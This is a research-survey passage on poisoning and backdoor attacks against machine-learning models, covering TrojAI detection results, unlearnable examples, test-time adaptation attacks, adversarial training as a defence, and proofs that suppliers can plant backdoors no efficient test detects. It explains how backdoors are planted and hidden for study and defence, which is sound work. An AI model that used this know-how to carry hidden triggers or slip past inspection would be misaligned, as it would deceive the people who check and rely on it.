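If a defence cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91%, it scores (0.90 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.94. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is only slightly better than having no defence.

Most defences weakened the backdoors without greatly reducing clean accuracy, but scores fell sharply on Tiny ImageNet, the largest of the four datasets. Disabling a trigger did not always restore the correct answer, especially on datasets with many classes. Some attacks did better against certain defences at a medium poisoning share than at a high one, because large numbers of poisoned examples can be easier to detect. Many defences also depended heavily on their settings, so a test at one poisoning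 share with well-chosen settings may not predict how a defence will perform under other conditions.

The largest public test of model inspection was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020 and has now ended. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 trained models, about half of them with backdoors. Of these models, 6,790 were image classifiers and only 194 came from the rounds on large language models. Teams submitted detection software, and the evaluators ran it without internet access on hidden models, so the teams could not study those models by hand. Because the models were already trained, the evaluators could test a new detector without retraining anything.

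Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, but it took a lot of computation. Analysing the parameters was faster and worked best on small models when similar reference models were available. Both approaches could raise false alarms because some clean models had learned accidental shortcuts that behaved like triggers.

Detectors also became too specialised to each round's training data. Reese and colleagues found that many worked well across different network designs but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. In one language-model round, four detectors scored perfectly on the official test. When the evaluators tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case was close to random guessing.

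In its final year, the programme added rounds on repairing models. Some methods greatly weakened backdoors while preserving most of the model's accuracy, but Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that no part of the backdoor remains. The datasets are public, and other US government programmes plan to continue the work. TrojAI did not test speech models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents.

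## What training-time and test-time attacks have in common

Evasion and poisoning attackers both try to raise a model's loss by changing data within some limit, but a poisoner's changes affect predictions on test inputs only through the parameters the model learns. The two attacks are similar enough that images altered for evasion can also ruin a training set, though the effect depends on how much of it the attacker controls.

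### The two objectives

Suppose each attacker may change an image by at most ε. The evader takes the trained parameters θ as given and solves

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y)

An availability poisoner who may alter every training image solves

max over all ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of E[loss(f(x; θ(δ)), y)], where θ(δ) minimises Σ loss(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here δᵢ is the change to training image xᵢ, θ(δ) is the set of parameters learned from the altered images, and E is the average over unaltered test inputs. This is the two-level poisoning objective from earlier, with average loss as the measure of harm.

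*An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) describes a simple evasion attack as a control problem with one step. The attacker changes the pixels once, and the model is used only to determine whether the change worked. In a poisoning attack, the attacker has to steer the learner through a whole training run.

Some of the same factors also help both kinds of attack succeed. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) described both in one optimisation framework and studied when an attack designed on a substitute model also works on the target model. For both evasion and poisoning, transfer depended on how inherently vulnerable the target was and how complex the substitute was.

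| | Evasion attack | Poisoning attack |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The trained model | The learning algorithm and, unless there is a trigger, the test inputs |
| What the attacker alters | A test input | Some or all of the training set |
| When the attacker acts | After training | Before or during training |
| Which inputs the model gets wrong | The altered one | A few chosen inputs (targeted) or ordinary inputs in general (availability) |
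| What a test costs | One trained model, then a search for each test input | A new training run for each poisoned dataset |
| How long the effect lasts | Until the model changes, or longer if the altered input transfers | As long as the model stays in use, and possibly in later models trained on the same data |

An availability attack is cheaper to measure than a targeted one, because researchers can score a single poisoned network on the whole test set.

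### Adversarial examples as training data

Ilyas and colleagues altered images towards a wrong label, labelled them that way, and showed that a network could learn from them. Nakkiran pointed out in 2019 that this experiment implies a way to corrupt data. If someone alters pictures of dogs towards "cat" but leaves them labelled "dog", a network trained on them may learn that cat patterns mean "dog".

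Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) tested this at scale in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They assumed a poisoner who could alter every training image and had a network trained on clean data, but did not know the victim network's design, starting parameters or training routine. They avoided the two-level problem by making ordinary adversarial examples against the clean network and keeping the correct labels. The victim then trained a network from scratch on the altered images.

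On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the new network classified 6.25% of unaltered test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, so the network had learned something systematically wrong. The same design reached 94.56% when trained on clean images and 90.52% when trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size. Halving the budget raised accuracy to 40.14%. At the full budget, five network designs all scored between about 6% and 11%.

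On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the result depended more on the kind of adversarial example. At the same budget, altering images towards any wrong class lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%. When Fowl and colleagues assigned each class its own wrong class and altered all its images towards that one, accuracy fell to 1.45%. They suggest that the first method pushes many images towards the same few classes, so the alterations are less useful for telling labels apart and a network may ignore them.

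Several further tests support the explanation that the network attaches useful patterns to the wrong labels:

- The poisoned network classified 99.99% of its altered training images correctly but only 6.16% of the original versions. The clean originals had in effect become adversarial examples for it.
- Its mistakes had the expected direction. If the poisoner had altered dogs towards "cat", the network called ordinary cats dogs.
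- When the researchers relabelled each altered image with the class it had been altered towards, accuracy on ordinary test images rose from 6.25% to between 76% and 79%, depending on the form of the new labels.
- After this relabelling, they removed every picture of a cat and trained again. The network could still recognise cats, apparently from the patterns added to pictures of another class.
- Images altered to fool an adversarially trained network did little damage as training data, and the victim still reached 81.79%. Such a network relies less on fragile patterns, so an attack on it has fewer of them to insert.

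Wallace's objection to the original experiment also applies to this relabelling, because the new labels may pass on what a trained network has learned, whatever the images contain. To check, Fowl and colleagues had the CIFAR-10 network label photographs of house numbers, then trained a new network on the photographs with those labels. The new network reached about 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above guessing but far below 79%. The labels alone therefore carry some information, but most of the effect seems to come from the altered images.

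Evidence outside image recognition is thinner. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), researchers altered harmless files so that a malware detector would flag them, and succeeded up to 97% of the time. When they added adversarial files to a detector's training data, harmless ones lowered detection more than malicious ones in some tests, but not substantially in others. The training sets were also small.

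### Data made useless for training

Most researchers in this line of work have wanted to protect data. A photographer, for instance, might want people to see her pictures online without letting a company train a model on them. Here the "attacker" is the data's owner, and the "victim" is whoever trains on it without permission.

In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) considered a similar use, in which an organisation releases data for research or peer review but does not want the recipient to build a good model from it. They called their method a "training time analogy of adversarial examples". It trained a second network to make small changes to the training images so that a simulated victim would do worse on clean data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.28% to 28.77% with a budget of about 8/255. On handwritten digits, with a much larger budget of 0.3, it fell from 99.32% to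 0.25%.

Feng and colleagues then gave the poisoned networks the added noise without the images. The CIFAR-10 network still returned the correct label 72.98% of the time, and the digit network 95.15% of the time, because they had learned to use the noise in place of the image's content.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, gave this kind of protected data its usual name. They reversed the goal of an adversarial example and looked for changes that make the training loss smaller:

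min over θ of E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

Error-minimising noise is found by minimising the loss over both the network's weights and the changes to the images, whereas adversarial training maximises the loss over the changes. If a change makes an image very easy to classify, the loss and its gradient are near zero, so the network learns little from the picture itself. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255, this noise reduced clean accuracy from about 95% to 19.93% when each image had its own pattern, and to 16.42% when all images in a class shared one.

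Huang and colleagues also reported that ordinary adversarial noise, made separately for each image, did not prevent learning. This contradicts the later result of 6.25% accuracy. The strength of the attack probably explains much of the difference. When Fowl and colleagues used a one-step attack instead of their longer search, the victim reached 76.35%, and accuracy fell as the search became more thorough.

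### Wrong features or shortcuts?

Noise that lowers the loss can also poison data successfully, which is hard to explain if poisoned data always teaches features of the wrong class. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a simpler common cause, that the added changes form easy patterns that predict the label. A linear classifier given only these changes fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the labels correctly, depending on the poisoning method, compared with 49.9% for clean CIFAR-10 images. A network that can predict the label from such a pattern has little need to learn what the objects look like. Yu and colleagues also found that artificial patterns with this property, unrelated to any real object, worked about as well as the optimised ones.

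*Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) tested networks trained on four sets of protected images in which every class had its own pattern or type of change. Accuracy was between 86% and 100% when test images carried the pattern of their own class, but at most 6.4% when they carried the pattern of the next class. A network trained this way behaves much like one with a separate backdoor for every class.

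However, the pattern does not have to be so simple. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) examined one effective method whose changes a linear classifier could fit with only 39.58% accuracy, lower than its accuracy on clean images.

They also checked what poisoned networks had learned. They kept all of a network's layers except the last, which turns features into labels, and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. This gave 35.97% accuracy with an untrained network, 69.99% with one trained on the adversarial examples of Fowl and colleagues, and only 39.56% with one trained on per-image error-minimising noise. The network trained on adversarial examples had learned useful features and attached them to the wrong labels, as Fowl and colleagues proposed, while the one trained on error-minimising noise had learned little besides the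 shortcut. Each explanation therefore seems right for a different kind of altered data.

On privacy, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that low test accuracy does not prove that a network has learned nothing from the protected images, because someone with a modest amount of clean data may be able to recover what it learned.

### Limits of the protection

These methods work best when the owner can alter all the training data. When Huang and colleagues protected 80% of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean, the network reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% when trained on the clean 20% alone. Fowl and colleagues found the same pattern with adversarial examples. When half the images were clean, the network reached 92.20% accuracy, compared with 92.48% when trained on the clean half alone.

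Whether this is a failure depends on the owner's aim. The protected images contributed almost nothing, which may satisfy someone who wants a company to gain nothing from her pictures but would disappoint someone who wants to damage the company's model. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) uses the first standard, rating a method as better when the mixed data give about the same accuracy as the clean part alone. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a method that does damage the model. Replacing half the images lowered accuracy to 69.68%, while the clean half alone gave 91.16%, so a trainer who could identify the protected images would do better to discard them.

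Protecting a whole class can work even when the rest of the data are clean. In a test of face recognition, Huang and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a training set. The trained model identified those 50 people in 16% of new, unaltered photographs and everyone else in 86%. But it still did well at judging whether two photographs of protected people showed the same person, because it had learned to compare faces from the thousands of people who were not protected.

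Pretrained models are a more serious problem, since many developers start from a network that already recognises common objects. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) retrained a network that had been pretrained on ImageNet. It reached 84.10% accuracy when retrained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and still reached 61.82% when the images contained error-minimising noise. On CIFAR-100 the protection almost vanished, with accuracy of 55.53% for protected images and 55.73% for clean ones. The protection returned as the researchers replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones. A network that already has a good representation of cats can link it to the label "cat" without using the added pattern.

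Li and colleagues designed a method for this situation that cut accuracy to 14.40% on CIFAR-10 and 20.77% on CIFAR-100. But it cannot protect pictures that people have already posted, which Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition*, regard as the basic weakness of the approach. A user alters a picture once, and that alteration must fool every future model, including models whose designers have studied it. A company can keep the pictures it has collected and wait for better methods. The researchers tested two tools for protecting faces, one with more than 500,000 downloads, and concluded that such tools give users a false sense of security.

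One possible response is to prove a limit on what anyone could learn from the data. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) computes an upper bound on clean accuracy that holds with a stated probability, but only for classifiers whose parameters lie within a certain region. The bound is loose, and a trainer can use methods that move the parameters outside that region.

Interest in protection has continued despite these results. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) also includes methods aimed at image generators. These methods succeed if the generator produces worse pictures or fails to learn a particular person's appearance.

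### Backdoors need both kinds of change

Geiping and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as an intermediate case between evasion and targeted poisoning. A backdoor attacker has to add a trigger at test time, but can wait until after training to decide which image the model should misclassify.

At test time, a backdoor attacker, like an evasion attacker, can alter an input to make a finished model misclassify it. The evasion attacker has to search for a weakness that ordinary training happened to leave, while the backdoor attacker uses one that was planted deliberately and usually needs no further search. A trigger that works on the poisoned model may have no effect on a clean one.

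### Models that adapt during use

When a model learns from the inputs it is classifying, its test data is also training data. Test-time adaptation methods adjust a model in this way, usually because conditions have changed since training. For example, a road-sign classifier trained on clear photographs might adapt to a week of fog. The new inputs have no labels, so some methods adjust the parameters to make the model's predictions more confident. Others recalculate the averages and variances that the network uses to rescale its internal activity.

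Even the second kind of adjustment makes one person's result depend on other people's inputs. Suppose a network processes 20 images together, averages some internal value across them, and subtracts that average from each image's value. The value averages 2 across 19 of the images, and an attacker submits the twentieth with a value of 42, which raises the overall average from 2 to 4. An unaltered image with a value of 3 is then 1 below the average instead of 1 above it, which may be enough to change its label.

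Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that such an attack can work on real networks. On a version of ImageNet with corrupted images, when 5% of a batch was malicious, the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong label more than 92% of the time to another user's image, which the attacker had not altered. The attacker altered only test inputs, as in evasion, but those inputs changed the model, which then mislabeled someone else's input, as in poisoning. This is again a two-level problem, with the model's brief update in place of a full training run.

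If the adaptation method resets the model after each batch, an attack affects only that batch, but if the model keeps its updates, later users may also get wrong answers. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, reduced one such model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83% with ten malicious inputs. Their attacker could not see the model's parameters or answers, but knew what kind of data it had been trained on.

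That setting favoured the attacker. When malicious inputs made up a tenth of a mixed stream, the same type of model lost only about 6 points of accuracy. Cong and colleagues note that these attacks are harder than ordinary poisoning because the model usually learns from each input only once, it updates only some of its parameters, and ordinary inputs keep adjusting it too.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that both of these studies had made unrealistic assumptions about the attacker. In the first, the attacker could see the model's current parameters and other users' images, and in the second, the attacker submitted all the malicious inputs before adaptation began. A customer of an online service would normally know at most the model's original parameters and see only their own inputs. The attacker also can't keep testing small variations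 on an unchanged model, because every query may change it. Under these restrictions, Su and colleagues found adapting models more robust than earlier work had suggested, although their new attack still did more damage than the older ones.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a later attack in which the attacker targets particular samples and tries to keep the model's other behaviour normal. Unlike a backdoor attacker, this attacker needs no access to the training data or parameters before deployment.

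### Where the comparison breaks down

A model can have adversarial examples even if nobody has tampered with its training data, so finding one is not evidence of tampering. Removing every corrupted training image would not make an ordinary network robust. A poisoned model can also misclassify unaltered inputs, and a perfect detector of altered inputs would not catch those mistakes.

The two attackers also need very different amounts of access. An evader changes only the image being classified, while Fowl and colleagues had to change all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to get their main result. When they left a tenth of the images clean, accuracy recovered to 85.34%. Their result is strong evidence about what adversarial examples contain, but much weaker evidence about what an outsider could do by altering 1% of a dataset.

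Adversarial examples can ruin a network when used as poisoned training data, yet adversarial training uses them to make a network robust. The outcome depends on whether the changes to the pictures stay fixed during training. In a poisoned dataset, a picture carries the same faint pattern every time the network sees it, so the network can learn to rely on that pattern. In adversarial training, the attack reverses a pattern once the network starts to rely on it, so the network has to find features that survive the attack.

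## Whether a defence at one stage protects the other

Adversarial training can also defend against poisoning. It works well and has a mathematical justification when the poisoner makes only small changes to correctly labelled images. Its effects against backdoors range from protecting the network almost completely to making it easier to poison.

### A bound for small changes to training images

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, considered a poisoner who moves each training input by at most ε, leaves the labels correct, and wants the model to do badly on ordinary data. If an altered image x̂ is within ε of the original x, then x is also within ε of x̂. An attacker who searches everything within ε of x̂ could therefore have chosen x, so the worst loss in that region is at least the loss on the original:

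loss(f(x), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x̂ + δ), y)

Averaging both sides over the data gives

R(f) on the original data ≤ R_adv(f) on the altered data

Suppose the budget is 8 and the poisoner raises a pixel value from 100 to 108. Adversarial training then covers every value from 100 to 116, which includes the original value.

The bound holds for any classifier, but only if the labels stay the same and the defender's budget is at least as large as the poisoner's. A larger budget than necessary makes the bound looser. The theorem also does not show that training will reach a low adversarial risk. If an attacker can still fool the network on half of the altered images, the bound guarantees only that the network classifies at least half of the originals correctly. The bound also does not cover evasion of the finished model. If the poisoner and a test-time attacker can each change an image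 by up to ε, the defender would need a low adversarial risk at 2ε to bound the error under both attacks, because the two changes can add up.

Networks did much better than the bound guarantees. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, six poisoning methods reduced the clean accuracy of ordinary training from 94.6% to between 9.4% and 61.4%. Adversarial training on the same poisoned sets gave 82.8% to 86.7%, compared with 85.2% on clean images. The poison therefore made almost no difference to adversarially trained networks, and the remaining loss of accuracy was the drop that adversarial training usually causes. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images barely helped.

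Fowl and colleagues point out that adversarial training on ImageNet reduces one network's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%, and they expect a larger drop on poisoned data. But a defender may be able to use a smaller budget than the poisoner's. When Tao and colleagues tested poison with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best budgets for the defender were between about 0.1 and 0.4, although the theorem gives no guarantee in that range. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) also reports that poisons are vulnerable to adversarial training with a smaller budget.

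Tao and colleagues used a simple model to explain the protection. Each input has one strong feature with an average of 1 in the correct direction, and many faint features with an average of η. The poisoner can shift each feature by 2η, which is enough to reverse the faint ones (to −η) or exaggerate them (to 3η). Adversarial training with the same budget handles the two cases differently:

- If the poisoner has reversed the faint features, the attack in training can reverse them again. They are useless to a robust classifier, which relies only on the strong feature.
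- If the poisoner has exaggerated them, the attack can reduce 3η to η, their original strength. The classifier still uses them, but no longer relies on them too much.

Adversarial training helps against a misleading pattern only if the changes allowed during training match that pattern. In one test, each input was a handwritten digit stacked on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. Ordinary networks used only the digit, so randomising the digits cut their accuracy to about 49%, no better than guessing between two classes. Earlier researchers had found that adversarial training with the same budget for both halves did not help. Tao and colleagues let the attack change the digit freely but not the photograph, and accuracy with randomised digits rose to about 90%. Setting these limits required knowing which part of the input was misleading.

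Other researchers have designed poisons specifically to defeat adversarial training. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) reports poisoned data that makes it ineffective. This is compatible with the theorem, which is of little use if the network cannot reach a low adversarial risk on the poisoned data.

### Training against simulated poisoning

A defender can also train a network against targeted poisoning. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) replaces the test-time attack in adversarial training with a poisoning attack. For each batch, the method treats some images as targets and temporarily alters the others to make the current network misclassify those targets. It then trains the network on all the images with their correct labels. The defender does not need to know the real target or have any data known to be clean.

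Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against undefended CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, and in none against defended ones. There were only 20 trials, so a true success rate of up to about 14% against defended networks is still plausible. But the test was demanding, because the attacker knew about the defence and prepared the poison on a network trained with it.

Training against simulated poisoning also preserved more accuracy than ordinary adversarial training. In a test where the defender retrained only the last layer, the Bullseye Polytope attack always succeeded against an undefended network with 92.0% clean accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 reduced the attack's success rate to 5%, but it also reduced clean accuracy to 77.8%. Training against simulated poisoning gave a success rate of 10% and clean accuracy of 88.6%. Two filters, including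 spectral signatures, stopped the attack completely with almost no loss of accuracy, but the researchers had given them the exact number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know.

Backdoors with visible patches were harder to stop. Training with patches of random noise reduced the success rate of a noise-like trigger from 69.9% to 29.8%, but reduced the success rate of a logo trigger only from 79.7% to 66.1%. Training with patches taken from other training images reduced both to about 26%. Searching for the worst possible patch to train with hardly helped, perhaps because the search is difficult and did not find it.

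### When adversarial training strengthens a backdoor

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that ordinary adversarial training can make a backdoor more effective. They added a small sticker to 5% of the training images, all from one class, and left the labels correct, then compared networks of the same design with and without adversarial training.

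| Dataset | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 93.4% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

The proposed explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely on features that survive small changes, such as a sticker. The sticker changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255, so the attack used in training cannot erase it, and it always appears with the same label. An ordinary network can also use faint patterns in the photographs, so it depends less on the sticker.

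The size of the effect varied a lot. On MNIST, a network with both adversarial training and an added denoising step reached 90.6% robust accuracy, and the backdoor succeeded only 20.8% of the time. On CIFAR-10, adding the denoising step without adversarial training made the network easier to backdoor but no more robust. Backdoor success rose to 99.6%, while robust accuracy stayed at 0%.

The meta-review by NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, questioned whether "trade-off" was the best description. It suggested the narrower claim that robust networks tend to use different features and are therefore more likely to learn triggers that always appear with the correct class. This claim fits the evidence better than a general conflict between the two kinds of robustness.

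Weng and colleagues also tested backdoor defences on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Spectral signatures found a smaller share of the poison when the network was adversarially trained, but reconstructing the trigger and then retraining worked better on these networks. For one complex trigger on CIFAR-10, this repair left the attack with a success rate of 39.3% in an ordinary network and 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. However, the comparisons used wrongly labelled poison for the ordinary networks and correctly labelled poison for the adversarially trained ones, so the training method may not explain all of the difference.

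### Do different threat models explain the disagreement?

The theorem by Tao and colleagues is consistent with these backdoor results because it limits mistakes on ordinary inputs, while a backdoor causes mistakes on inputs that contain a trigger. The sticker also exceeds the budget for which the theorem holds.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both the backdoor trigger and the type of perturbation used in adversarial training. With a patch as the trigger, ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10 made the backdoor stronger at budgets up to 12/255, as Weng and colleagues had found. At 16/255 the attack's success rate fell to almost zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, stopped the same backdoor with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy.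 When the trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image, a small ℓ∞ budget was enough to stop the backdoor, while spatial training left the attack's success rate at about 80%.

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch | Adversarial, moving pixels | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Patch | Random movement of pixels | 83.7% | 45.0% |
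| Whole image | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Whole image | Adversarial, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Whole image | Random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |

The table shows only the random changes that gave a similar clean accuracy. They did much less than adversarial training to stop the backdoors, so its benefit does not come merely from varying the pictures. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving pixels distorts a patch enough to stop the network from relying on it.

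A defender usually does not know what the trigger looks like, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of change. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. An attack designed for ℓ∞ adversarial training also failed against the combination, but it succeeded at most 48.7% of the time even against ordinary training, so this is weak evidence that the defence would stop a better attack. In the 2023 journal version, they found that spatial training stopped most patch backdoors with wrong labels, but not when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data.

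Labels may also explain part of the disagreement. In the main test by Weng and colleagues, the network could classify the poisoned images without using the sticker. If the labels are wrong, the network has to learn the trigger (or memorise the images) to fit them, so a defence that limits what the network can fit should weaken the backdoor. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied this case by adding a penalty to the training loss L:

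average of L + (κ/2) · average of ‖∇ₓL‖²

The penalty discourages the loss from changing quickly as the pixels change. It is closely related to adversarial training, which for a small ℓ2 budget adds roughly ε‖∇ₓL‖ to the loss. Granziol proved, in a simplified model of very wide networks, that the penalty weakens a backdoor planted with wrong labels but also reduces the network's capacity to fit its data. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty made the backdoor less successful but always lowered accuracy.

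Adversarial training does not always stop a backdoor, even when the trigger is the same type of change as the perturbations used in training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested a backdoor whose trigger was a kind of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training greatly raised robust accuracy in three network designs but did not reduce the backdoor's success. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises the experimental work as showing that robustness to certain adversarial attacks may make a model more vulnerable to backdoors. Neither robust accuracy nor backdoor success can be inferred from the other, and some researchers now report both for the same defence, as in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024).

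### Corrupted training data and test-time robustness

Fitting wrong labels can make a network more vulnerable to evasion, as in Nakkiran's task with black and white images. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that as the share of wrong labels increased, the error rate under attack rose sharply, while the ordinary error rate rose much more slowly. A standard accuracy test could therefore miss most of the damage.

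A network that fits a mislabelled image gives the wrong answer at that point and usually in a small region around it. Few test images fall inside such a region, but many may be close to one. Suppose each mislabelled example has a 0.1% chance of being within an attacker's reach of a given test image. If 1% of 50,000 training examples have wrong labels, about 39% of test images have at least one of them within reach. If 10% do, the figure is over 99%. Real photographs are much farther apart than this example assumes, but *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) shows that the kind of function a model tends to learn can make the effect of label noise much stronger.

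That paper also proves that a model that fits uniformly random label errors is certain to have adversarial risk once the training set is large enough. Its experiments suggest that people's natural labelling mistakes do less harm than uniformly random ones. A poisoner could do more harm than random errors by choosing which labels to change. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that fitting noise can cause very high adversarial risk even when the true relation between inputs and outputs is robust.

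Some defences against evasion also keep a network from memorising wrong labels. Stopping training early does this, and *How benign is benign overfitting?* offers this as a reason why it can reduce adversarial vulnerability. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* cites earlier work showing that adversarial training does not memorise label noise.

Poisoning can also weaken certificates of robustness. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) studies this for randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. A certificate describes the trained model, so corrupted training data can leave it mathematically correct but covering only very small changes to the input.

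### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some settings, a customer who buys a trained model cannot detect a backdoor by testing the model's robustness. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly. Without the key, nobody can detect the backdoor in a reasonable time.

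To make this precise, let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ the one with the backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T accepts h] − Pr[T accepts h̃]| is negligible

Here "efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. A tester with enough computation might still find the backdoor.

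Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in what the tester can see:

- If the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, a supplier can add an undetectable backdoor to any model. The proof relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding even one input on which the two models disagree would be as hard as forging a signature.
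- If the tester can also inspect the parameters and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple models built from random features. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but tampers with its random numbers. To detect this, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable, such as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

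The first result needs only the weak assumption that one-way functions exist, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. The second result needs stronger assumptions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which excludes ordinary pretrained networks.

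Both results concern a dishonest supplier, not an outsider who corrupts some training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through data would probably not meet their definition, because filters such as spectral signatures can find them. Granziol identifies conditions under which effective poison leaves almost no spectral trace, but that defeats only one kind of test.

### What this means for checking robustness

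Suppose a training method always produced a perfectly robust classifier h, and a supplier could plant an undetectable backdoor in it. Every input to the backdoored version h̃ would then have an adversarial example, but no efficient test could tell h̃ from h. AutoAttack is an efficient test, so it would give both models nearly the same score.

A mathematical certificate would not solve the problem. A sound method can never certify the backdoored model h̃ as robust, because h̃ is not robust. If an efficient, sound method regularly certified h, it could be used to tell the two models apart, which the definition rules out. Such a method must therefore almost always fail to certify h, even though h is robust. This argument applies only to training methods in which a supplier can plant such a backdoor. If an efficient, sound method does certify the models that a training procedure produces, then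 no undetectable backdoor within the certified budget exists for that procedure.

Researchers have since extended the theory to more kinds of models. One approach covers a class of neural networks and some language models, even when the tester can see the parameters, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes it as far from practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies related ideas to modern image classifiers. Many of the more practical methods rely on weaker or purely experimental notions of undetectability, so failure to find a backdoor with existing tools should not count as proof that it is undetectable.

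### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) considered three ways to disable a backdoor without detecting it. One is for the supplier to prove that it ran the agreed training program correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and it would take much more computation than training alone. This is also hard to do when the customer relies on the supplier's expertise to design the training. Another is for the customer to train the model a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors survive this.

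The customer's remaining option is to add random noise to each input before classifying it, as in randomized smoothing. This can work if the customer knows the size of the input changes that trigger the backdoor. But a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor triggered by larger changes, and enough noise to stop those might make the model useless.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, took a different approach, based on an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of those two answers. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most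 common result, without having to find out which inputs cause errors. After 101 attempts, the correct answer has a majority about 99% of the time.

A similar method can correct a machine learning model if the true labels follow a suitable mathematical rule. For example, if the labels are close to a linear function of the input, the user can calculate the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers on several random ones. An accurate model is usually right on these because each looks like an ordinary input. Randomized smoothing instead uses inputs close to the suspicious one, and a supplier can corrupt the model's answers on all such inputs with hardly any effect on its overall accuracy.

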